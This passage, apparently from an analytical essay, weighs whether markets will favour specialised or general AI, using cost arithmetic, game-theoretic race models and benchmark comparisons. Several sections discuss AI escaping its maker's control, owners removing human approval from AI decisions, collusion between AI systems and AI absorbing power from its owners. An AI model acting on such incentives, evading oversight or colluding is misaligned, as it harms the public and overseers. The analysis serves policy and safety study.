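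| Two hand-offs, and every cost halves, including building | $0.025 | 1.8 million |

The third row holds only if the specialists' costs stay the same. That could happen if a firm built its assembly line two years ago and can't afford to rebuild it. But cheaper chips make small models cheaper to run too, and a better general model can be distilled into better specialists. If all costs fall by the same proportion, the threshold doesn't change. General AI gains from falling prices only if its price falls faster than the cost of building and running an assembly line.

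The rule also assumes that the general model does the whole job without hand-offs. In practice, it may call other software or pass work to copies of itself, and then k should count only the extra hand-offs in the assembly line. The rule assumes, too, that both options produce equally good work. A firm might pay more for the assembly line if it made fewer expensive mistakes.

Even with these qualifications, hand-offs limit how finely a firm can divide a job. At the original prices, a fifth hand-off would make the line more expensive to run than the general model. A line with 18 steps, like the pin factory, has 17 hand-offs, which would add 34 cents to a job that the general model does for ten cents. To make such a line worthwhile, engineers would have to cut the cost of each hand-off to about half a cent.

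### From advice to action

Wang would limit what an AI can reach as well as what it knows. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen gives reasons to expect that pressure on owners will lead them to remove such limits. His "tool AI" only supplies information, leaving people to decide and act. "Advisory AI" is a clearer term here because Tegmark uses "tool AI" more broadly, for controllable AI.

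Part of the argument is that as AI gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed for each decision, so an AI's owner has more reason to remove it. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to analyse a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a later AI needs only one second, removing the person cuts the time from 61 seconds to one. In high-speed share trading, waiting for a person's approval would be unworkable.

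People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", people and chess programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams were losing more and more games because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

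The other part of the argument is that being able to act can make an AI more intelligent. An AI that chooses its own data can gather more where it is most uncertain, much as researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can stop the trial early. An AI can also decide which parts of a problem deserve more computation. Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best adviser, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps.

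The proof leaves out the harm that mistakes cause. An agent may do a lot of damage while it learns when to hold back, and a cautious buyer might well prefer a slightly less clever adviser. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, could slow or stop the shift to agents in some places, but expects the pressure for it to persist.

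*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, argues that the best plan an advisory AI can offer may be one that the AI carries out itself. If its owner asks for the best plan using everything the owner has, those resources include the AI, which may be the most capable of them.

None of this requires a general AI, since self-driving cars and trading programs are narrow and still act without asking. Breadth becomes more useful as owners hand over more jobs. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a worry that the incentives to give a specialised tool more general capabilities will prove too strong, because an AI that can take on more tasks is more helpful. An agent that books business travel, for example, might have to read a contract, repair a spreadsheet and write to a hotel in Portuguese.

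Gwern's argument therefore weakens Wang's case for limits on access more than the forecast that AIs will have narrow skills. Wang's research AI cannot spend money or run an experiment without partners. A laboratory that let it order materials and choose the next experiment would probably get results sooner, which would give rival laboratories a reason to do the same.

Drexler thinks this pressure is more limited. He argues in his report that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that people can guide and monitor the work from outside the fastest loops. This seems right for decisions that come up a few times a year, where taking a day to think does little harm. It is less convincing where many decisions come in quick succession. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey on the search for a cure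 for cancer. McCluskey guesses that having people check each subtask might delay a cure by hours, or perhaps by months. A delay of hours would be worth accepting for safety. A delay of months would mean many more deaths, and a company that skipped the checks could present itself as the more humane one.

### Soares's objection to separate services

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services would divide the work among many bounded systems. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published an imaginary conversation with Drexler. In it, Soares argued that splitting AI into services must fail, because either the services miss "the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back every danger the split was meant to avoid. Soares also warned that the imaginary Drexler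 might not represent the real one fairly.

"Too weak to matter" here means too weak to help people end the period in which someone might build a catastrophic AI. Soares doubted that narrow AIs could do this before an undivided system got out of hand. Services that fail this test could still be very profitable, for example by translating documents or processing insurance claims. The first half of the dilemma is therefore unconvincing as a claim about what companies will sell.

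The second half matters more for markets, for a reason Ngo had given three years earlier. Somebody has to divide a new job into parts, give each part to the right service and notice when the results don't fit together. If an AI does this, it needs a broad understanding of the world and may have to follow a plan for months. Ngo suspected that Drexler would want to build this overseer out of bounded services too, but it would still have to compete with a unified one, and whether it could is an open question.

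Some jobs may not divide well. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it constantly, and could not see how to split that work between a service for understanding and a service for writing essays. Ngo didn't deny that a powerful AI might have separate parts, but objected to parts whose roles and connections people have to specify or understand, because training often finds better arrangements than engineers do. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, training shapes both the experts and the router that chooses between them. The hand-offs inside such a model take very little computation, but people can't read them as they could read a report passed between two services.

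When Soares's objection came up in a later online discussion, Drexler replied that it confused the services model with a separate argument about preventing AIs from colluding, which never assumed that their intelligence had to be limited. Drexler argued that collusion between highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that developers could quite naturally create. In later articles, Drexler describes "open agencies", structured systems in which language models take on different roles and people guide the whole.

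This is a reasonable answer about safety, but it considerably weakens the case that markets will favour specialised AI. If each service may be as intelligent as its developer likes, and one language model can play most of the roles, then the services are specialised only in the tasks they are assigned. Soares would probably say that the second half of the dilemma had come true. Drexler would answer that a general intelligence in a bounded role is not the danger Soares had in mind.

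Hanson defends the services model with a different argument, based on long-standing economic research into when firms make something themselves and when they buy it from others. Firms tend to keep work in-house if it needs tight coordination with their main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson compares Drexler's critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. Hanson thinks the critics assume, without much evidence, that AI work comes in large lumps that would be inefficient to break up.

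The comparison is a useful corrective, because Ngo and Soares don't measure how large the lumps are. But a firm's size is different from the breadth of its AI, since a small firm can use a very general model and a large one can run thousands of narrow models. The make-or-buy literature also explains firms made of people, who can't copy their knowledge into one another. Hanson mentions that the fixed costs of complying with regulation encourage large firms, which anyone drafting rules to promote small specialised systems would have to consider.

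Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quotes, expected services to come first because systems that engineers divide into parts need less computing and tend to be available sooner. Shah thought a single general system would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. This reverses Wang's order, in which general ability comes before specialisation.

### A general base with specialists on top

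General and specialised AI may also depend on each other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model a market in which one company (the developer) builds a general base and another (the specialist) adapts it to a particular field. They first agree on how to split the revenue, then the developer decides how much to invest in the base and the specialist decides how much to improve it. In the paper's example, the developer receives 80% of the revenue. The developer raises performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. Their combined revenue is 25, of which the developer gets 20 and the specialist gets 5, before costs.

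A larger share gives a company more reason to invest but leaves its partner with less. Call the developer's share δ. In one version of the model, the developer pays c₀a² to reach performance a, and the specialist pays c₁d² to add a further improvement d. Revenue equals a + d. Each company invests until a little more performance would cost as much as it earns, which gives

a = δ / 2c₀ and d = (1 − δ) / 2c₁.

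Suppose c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, so improvements are cheaper for the specialist. A developer that took all the revenue would invest until a = 0.5, the specialist would add nothing, and the developer's profit would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If the developer took only two-thirds, it would build a worse base, with a = 1/3, but the specialist would add another 1/3. Revenue would rise to 2/3 and the developer's profit would be 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3, so even a developer that could dictate the terms would earn more by giving the specialist a third of the revenue.

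However, a developer that dictates terms shares nothing with the specialist when the specialist's improvements cost at least as much as its own. Laufer and colleagues also examine several fairer ways to settle the bargain and find that most involve sharing even when one side's costs are far higher. They present these as standards for a good bargain and don't claim that real companies follow them.

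When the base serves many fields, the developer pays for it once and collects revenue from each, so economies of scope are built into the model. The companies in those fields respond in one of three ways. A contributor, which might be a law firm's software supplier, improves the base before selling it. A free-rider sells it unchanged, as a shop would if it put its own name on a ready-made chatbot. An abstainer stays out because even the best available product would lose money. The choice depends largely on whether selling the unimproved base would cover the company's costs, and whether a small further investment would bring in more than it cost.

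The model leaves out two things that would matter in practice. In the basic version, both companies get nothing if they fail to agree, but a real AI developer can sell its general-purpose AI directly and perhaps enter the specialist's field itself, which would weaken the specialist's bargaining position. The model also has only one developer, whereas rivals offering other base models would strengthen the specialist's position.

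The companies in this arrangement are specialised, and their products look specialised to customers. The underlying AI usually isn't, because fine-tuning is not meant to remove a general model's other abilities, and a free-rider does not change the model at all. A fine-tuned product counts as specialised AI only if the company also shrinks the model until those abilities are gone, or restricts what the model can do. Companies might shrink models to save money, but they have less reason to pay for checking that an unwanted ability has disappeared.

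A market like this would contain many specialised products but only a handful of general bases. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that a flaw in one base could turn up in products across the economy, but also that the bases would be easier to control because so few companies would build them.

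## Why competition might produce general AI even at a loss to everyone

Even if cheap specialised AI systems took over most routine work, a few companies might still try to build superintelligence, because the first to succeed could earn far more than any seller of tax or translation software. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. These estimates cover all AI, so they don't show how much more a general system could earn than specialised ones, but a company may find even a small chance of such a large reward worth pursuing.

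The risks of general AI fall largely on people other than its makers. If a superintelligence escaped its maker's control, the victims would include billions of people who had never bought anything from the company. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in the price. General AI could therefore be profitable for its maker and still leave the world worse off. Competition can leave the companies themselves worse off too.

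### Tegmark's suicide race

In the online post *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues against a plan that its supporters call the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that joined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had set out a version of this plan. Tegmark expected it to make China race as well, and both sides to cut corners on safety.

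Tegmark distinguishes an ordinary arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one reaches the finish. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Most safety work on language models, he writes, has trained them not to say harmful things, which is different from giving them harmless goals. His argument applies whenever AGI arrives, provided it arrives before a reliable method of control.

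Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, which people can control and use to reach specific goals. He believes it could deliver almost everything people now hope for from AI, including new medicines, fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and personal tutoring. He thinks AGI would add little for now, and he would happily wait another couple of decades for a safe version. In the meantime, national safety standards would hold companies to tool AI.

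Tegmark was writing mainly about countries, but companies face a similar problem.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep making specialised AI or to build a general system. The table gives their hypothetical profits, with firm A's first.

| | B stays narrow | B builds general AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays narrow** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A builds general AI** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

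If B stays narrow, A earns 5 by building general AI and 3 by staying narrow. If B builds general AI, A earns 2 by building it too and 1 by staying narrow. So A builds general AI regardless of what B does, and B reasons the same way. They earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each by staying narrow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay narrow wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept it.

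Wang would probably dispute the numbers. If specialised AI is the better product for most jobs, a firm that built general AI alone might earn only 2.5, and its narrow rival might keep enough customers to earn 2.5 as well. Neither firm would then want to build general AI. We can't tell from the game who is right about the profits, but it does show that Wang's forecast depends on specialised AI being more profitable than being the only firm with general AI, and on it surviving competition from a rival that has general AI.

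### Adding a shared loss

Now suppose that general AI brings a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of 3 to each firm if anyone builds it. A second general AI adds nothing to the risk. The profits become:

| | B stays narrow | B builds general AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays narrow** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A builds general AI** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B stays narrow, A now does better by staying narrow too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B builds general AI, A still does better by building it too, getting −1 instead of −2, because the disaster threatens A either way. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: both firms stay narrow, or both build general AI. Both much prefer the first, but each has to trust the other to choose it.

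Staying narrow is better for A if it trusts B enough to do the same. If A thinks B will stay narrow with probability q, A expects 3q − 2(1 − q) from staying narrow and 2q − (1 − q) from building, so q must be more than 1/2. More generally, if the expected loss is L and L is more than 2, q must be more than 1/(L − 1). With a loss of 11, q would only need to be more than 10%. A firm's own conduct also affects the odds. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

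Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds the same two stable outcomes in a game about whether to let AI design its own successors. Conitzer compares the game to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if either lights one and the house is flammable, everything they own will burn. Someone living there alone would never take the risk. But if one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other can't protect their belongings by abstaining.

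Conitzer suggests that the neighbours might drift into that position, crazy as it seems. Perhaps they have always lit tiny, harmless candles, and one day the shops sell only huge ones. AI companies may likewise expect their rivals to build dangerous systems because everyone built the earlier, safer ones. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar point about states in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" and not a prisoner's dilemma.

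The result changes if each new builder adds its own risk, a case Conitzer also considers. In the two-firm game, a second general AI would raise the expected loss to 6. A firm whose rival was building would then get −4 by building too and −2 by staying out, so it would stick to narrow AI whatever the rival did. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these assumptions.

Tegmark needs something close to the second one. In the discussion under his post, he said that the United States and China would each hold back out of self-interest, without an agreement, once their leaders understood the payoffs. That would follow if each builder added a lot to the danger, but if a single uncontrolled AI were enough to ruin everyone, it would follow only if ruin were so certain that nobody could gain by building. A commenter objected that the only winning move is "agreement", not "not to play", which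 is right in the game with a shared loss.

Enforcement can keep firms from building general AI even if they don't trust each other. If each firm that built it faced a penalty of slightly more than 1, a firm would no longer gain by joining a rival that was already building it, and the only stable outcome would be for every firm to build narrow AI. Without the shared loss, the penalty would have to be more than 2. Fear of disaster therefore reduces the penalty a regulator needs to impose, provided that the firms feel that fear.

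### When firms count only part of the loss

A firm that builds general AI alone gains 2 in profit before any loss. All narrow is therefore stable only if each firm's own expected loss from a disaster is more than 2. Suppose the public bears half of the expected loss of 3, so that each firm counts only 1.5. Building alone then pays 3.5, which is more than the 3 a firm gets under all narrow, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

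This may be a realistic case, because shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, however much damage the company does. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the directors too, but even directors who cared a great deal about their own lives might give little weight to the lives of the other eight billion people.

Doubt about the risk has the same effect. If the expected loss of 3 comes from a 10% chance of losing 30, a firm that puts the chance at 5% will count only 1.5. Some well-informed people put the chance much lower. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026), Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, accepts that AI is very capable but puts the danger of it causing human extinction on a par with that of an alien landing.

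The race starts even if only one firm doubts the full loss of 3. The other firm may accept that figure, but it still does better by building if it expects the first to build.

| Loss that each firm counts | Stable outcomes | Confidence in the rival needed to stay narrow |
|---|---|---|
| None | All general | No amount is enough |
| 1.5 | All general | No amount is enough |
| 3 | All narrow or all general | More than 50% |
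| 11 | All narrow or all general | More than 10% |
| 3 for one firm, 1.5 for the other | All general | No amount is enough for the doubter |

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that greater danger deters nobody once a race is under way and each side assumes that the other will continue. Tan expects that smaller disasters along the way wouldn't deter anyone either. The two-firm game has the same logic. A firm whose rival builds gains 1 by building too, whether the shared loss is 3 or 3,000, because it suffers that loss either way. Abraham and colleagues found that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risk exceeds the advantage of being first, but they were modelling the choice before a race begins.

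Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, which may be true of a military contest between superpowers but is less obviously true of software companies. Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make the builder alone liable for the harm, which works like the penalty above. The second is to make the builder share the profit. If a firm that built general AI alone had to give 1.5 of its profit to its rival, the rival would get −0.5 by sticking to narrow AI and −1 by building general AI too, so it would have no reason to join the race.

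### Rivals that watch each other

Real firms choose more than once and can respond to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. As a firm advances, its own profit rises at a rate α and its rival's falls at a smaller rate β.

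A firm that slows to the speed of safety research while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress does it less harm. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these losses are 1 and 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh show that the outcome depends on how the risk of disaster, suitably averaged over a race, compares with these two figures. Below 0.5, lasting restraint isn't stable. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the two-firm game with a shared loss. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

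Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain in the middle range. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the more tempting it is to do so. Outside evaluators who track unreleased models would shorten the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh show that companies might restrain themselves without government help. In their model, both firms slow down, building general AI only as fast as safety research allows, but neither turns to specialised systems. Such a market could be much safer and still produce no AI assembly lines.

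*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty, then by the paper's formulas a mutual pause is stable once each state thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. But a mutual race also remains stable until that ratio reaches about 8.9. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

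The leading state may pause while the state behind it races, seeing its only chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly recognise the danger, citing opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These are better evidence of concern than of willingness to give up a lead. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads and which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

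### Controllable AI and narrow AI

Tegmark calls his alternative "tool AI", which makes it sound narrower than it is. When a commenter asked whether tool AI was safer than other kinds, Tegmark replied that he had defined it as controllable. The commenter objected that most people would think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own. By Tegmark's definition, an agent that could do every office job would qualify if its maker could guarantee control over it. So would Wang's research AI, which might know more science than any human.

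Tegmark's case therefore overlaps only partly with Wang's. Both would welcome a system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and reject an all-purpose superintelligence that nobody could control. They could disagree about a general AI with a firm guarantee of control. Tegmark would let companies sell it, but Wang would still want to split its powers among several types of AI. A narrow AI for designing viruses is a harder case, because it could be perfectly controllable and still be terrible to sell freely. Tegmark compares such tools to plastic explosives, which governments already let only certain people buy.

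Tegmark's claim that tool AI could deliver nearly all the benefits of AI is also less informative under this definition. If tool AI includes any useful system that people can control, it leaves out only the benefits of AI that people can't control, which few buyers would miss. That doesn't mean *narrow* AI could deliver nearly all the benefits, and Tegmark's examples show this only for some fields. Protein prediction and self-driving cars don't need a general system, but personal tuition in every subject might.

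One commenter made the related objection that the definition assumes what Tegmark needs to prove. It is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, because it works in one small domain. Many people want to buy a broad assistant that manages their daily affairs, but nobody knows how to guarantee that people can control one. Another commenter doubted that tool AI could compete with the language models already on sale in 2024. A third warned that even a controllable assistant could help someone build an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark answered that sensible standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. That brings him closer to Wang, whose proposal centres on limiting what each assistant may do.

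If Tegmark is right that AGI adds little, the race becomes easier to stop. If the payoff from building general AI alone were 3.2 instead of 5, any expected loss above 0.2 would make the all-narrow outcome stable. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute goes further in *Control Inversion*, a paper summarised by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*. He argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will absorb power from its owners instead of granting it to them. If he is right, companies would gain little of the power they hope for from general AI, but those that expect to gain it will still race to build it.

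In the forum discussion, Wang replied that Tegmark seems to assume there will be only one type of superintelligent AI. Wang expects many types, each with its own rules. This is a fair criticism of a policy that treats all powerful AI alike, but it doesn't refute the race argument. A market with many kinds of specialised AI could still include one company that builds a general superintelligence, and a single such system would be enough to cause harm if the danger is as Tegmark describes.

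### Newport's diagnosis

The race argument assumes that companies act by calculating profits and risks. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, offered a different explanation in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic pursue superintelligence mainly out of ideology. In his view, their leaders and staff believe that humanity's fate depends on who wins the race, so they care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the experiments behind the Hugging Face intrusion, though he accepts that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may also have played a part.

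Newport thinks useful AI doesn't require the pursuit of general AI. Self-driving cars and protein predictors have little to do with large language models, he argues, and companies could steadily improve language-model products while following ordinary safety rules. He still supports intervention because the labs "seem incapable of such reforms".

Newport also says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that it is "many, many key technical innovations away". Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with that. A reader replied that leading models scored no better than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, early in the year and solved it completely within months. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that work with the company's Claude models had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams'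 *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer responded to the news by saying that "superintelligence is arriving".

A proof in mathematics doesn't make an AI better than people at everything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), thought superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. But Newport's confidence that they are far off no longer looks justified. Even if he is right about the limits of language models, companies could turn to another method, as a reader of his earlier essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* pointed out.

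His account of the labs' motives could still be correct, and it is compatible with a race. If each lab believes that the wrong winner would be a catastrophe, coming second looks worse, and each has another reason to build. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* (2026), Newport complains that companies describe the harms their models will cause while "acting helpless". In the two-firm game, a company whose rival is certain to build really is helpless on its own, because holding back lowers its payoff by 1 and prevents nothing. It can still seek an agreement or a law. Amodei has called legislation the only solution, in a passage that Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*.

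If ideology drives the labs, as Newport argues, higher profits from specialised AI won't directly change their aims. But the labs need money, and if he is also right that useful products don't require superintelligence, a competitor that didn't pursue it could charge less and win their customers. Investors might then insist that the labs change course. So even if his diagnosis is right, markets could influence the labs more than he allows, unless the investors share the ideology or research towards superintelligence also produces the best products.

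If the labs are in a race, market pressure can keep them to specialised AI only by changing the payoffs, and a modest improvement isn't enough. Suppose cheaper specialised systems raise the profit from both firms staying narrow from 3 to 4. Without a shared loss, a firm that builds general AI alone still earns 5, so both firms still build it. With a shared loss of 3 that both firms take seriously, the same improvement lowers the trust each needs in the other from one-half to one-third. A growing market for specialised AI would then make an agreement easier to keep, although the firms would still have to reach one.

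## Tests of specialised against general models

The profits in the two-firm game depend partly on how well a general model does a specialist's job, which researchers can measure. Since 2023 they have compared general and specialised models in finance, medicine, programming and mathematics. The general model was often newer and had probably used more computing power, so its wins don't prove that breadth helped. Some tests used specialised models trained for a whole field, such as medicine, while others used models trained for a single fixed task, such as sorting headlines. The single-task models have done much better against general models.

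### A finance model and its rivals

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, built one of the best-known models for a single field. Its engineers explain in *BloombergGPT* (2023) that general models served the company's varied needs well, but that most of its uses were financial and a specialised model would serve those better. They trained a 50-billion-parameter model on general text and on financial documents that Bloomberg's analysts had gathered over 40 years. It easily beat existing models on financial tasks.

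OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, March 2023. That summer, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran it on public financial test sets for *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They compared its scores with those Bloomberg had published and with those of small models that other researchers had each trained for one task.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small single-task model |
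|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the mood towards one aspect of a story | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about figures in reports | 76 | 43 | 61 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses right answers or adds wrong ones.

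GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by the widest margins on multi-step arithmetic and news sentiment. BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names, and this is weak evidence for financial training because GPT-NeoX, an older general model, did just as well. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't separate the effect of its broader training from the effect of its scale.

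The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did. The headline sorter was a version of BERT, a 2018 language model whose standard form has 110 million parameters, about 1/450 as many as BloombergGPT. Another small model beat GPT-4 by 56 to 47 at working out how two names in a company filing are related. BloombergGPT therefore faced competition from both a general model that reasoned better and much smaller models that each did one task.

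Those tiny models can do poorly on text unlike their training data. The name-finder that scored 83 was trained on financial agreements much like the ones in the test. When trained on a general collection of text instead, it scored 17, less than half of GPT-4's score without any examples. A firm whose documents change often would have to keep retraining such a model.

### Medical exams and doctors' questions

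In 2023 Google fine-tuned a general model on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which set records on medical exams. About six months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 had beaten it without medical fine-tuning. The main test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

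The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, changed only the prompt, the text that a model receives with each question. For each exam question, software found similar questions in a training set and showed them to GPT-4 with their answers and step-by-step explanations that GPT-4 had written. The software then asked the exam question several times, reordering the answer options each time, and took the most common answer. GPT-4's error rate was 27% lower than the best specialised model's, or about 10 wrong answers in 100 instead of 13. Med-PaLM 2 had used as many as 44 model calls per question, and the new method used about a tenth of that.

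The prompting added nine points to GPT-4's score, and with a plain prompt it would have lost to the specialised model. The result is hard to call a win for an untouched general model, because the method relies on a stock of medical questions with known answers. The rest of the method isn't specific to medicine, though, and the researchers also used it on exams in law, accounting and nursing. To check that they hadn't tuned the method to the test, they held back a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the others. Too little has been published to compare the computing behind the two models. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had a commercial interest in the result.

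Microsoft's follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), presents medical pre-training as crucial when models were small but unnecessary for larger general models. That may hold for exams but not for every medical task. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), the results split as they did in finance. GPT-4 beat every other language model tested, medical or general, on all the datasets, but at picking out disease names in text it had an F1 score of 71.3, compared with 90.0 for the best existing system.

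Several teams repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models, and their results conflict. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general ones consistently beat medical ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. Baichuan M3 did, however, beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%, and the medical models did well for their size.

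*Medmarks* (2026) is a fairer test of specialisation itself, because it compares medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from. The two versions share almost all their training, and the medical version usually won. However, a newer general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, narrowly beat one of the medical models on one of the benchmark's test sets, with a win rate of 0.559 against 0.552. It was still behind on open-ended questions, at 0.413 against 0.476. Fine-tuning seems to improve a model in its field, but newer general models may reduce that advantage.

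The best recent result for a specialised tool comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, while at work. Practising doctors compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and called the rest a tie. OpenEvidence also led the other two, and came first for usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

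OpenEvidence had some advantage in this comparison because the questions came from its own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. Feng and colleagues found that its lead shrank but didn't disappear among doctors without accounts, and that its margin on accuracy fell from 25 percentage points to 14 on questions from HealthBench, an outside test. But a 2025 study cited in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models beat OpenEvidence and a similar product on exam questions and clinical judgement.

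Grading may explain part of the disagreement. *LiveMedBench* scores answers automatically against lists of criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues argue that direct comparison by experts is more accurate. When they had the three general models judge the same pairs, the models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 notably favoured its own answers. The tests also cover different kinds of specialist, since *LiveMedBench* compares models, while Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, a finished product. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in the quality of its sources. That lead may come more from the search and engineering around the model than from the model's medical training, so a product like this could win while running on a general model.

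The evidence is clearer for fixed medical tasks. *Profiling Hallucinations* tested how well general models match medical terms to entries in standard vocabularies. On average, they were less accurate than models built for the task, and they often invented entries. This was in November 2026, so improvements in general models had not eliminated the advantage that Li and colleagues saw in single-task models in 2023.

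### Programming contests

In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils with six problems worth 100 points each. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares o1-ioi with a general successor.

The o1-ioi system was o1, a general reasoning model, trained further on programming and given a hand-designed strategy. It split each problem into its separately scored parts and wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It then ran the programs on test inputs it had generated, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups with a scoring formula and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, about average for a contestant. Submitting 50 programs picked at random would have scored 156, so the hand-designed strategy added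 57 points.

OpenAI's next model, o3, had no such strategy. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. It scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal. During training, o3 had learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and check a faster one against it.

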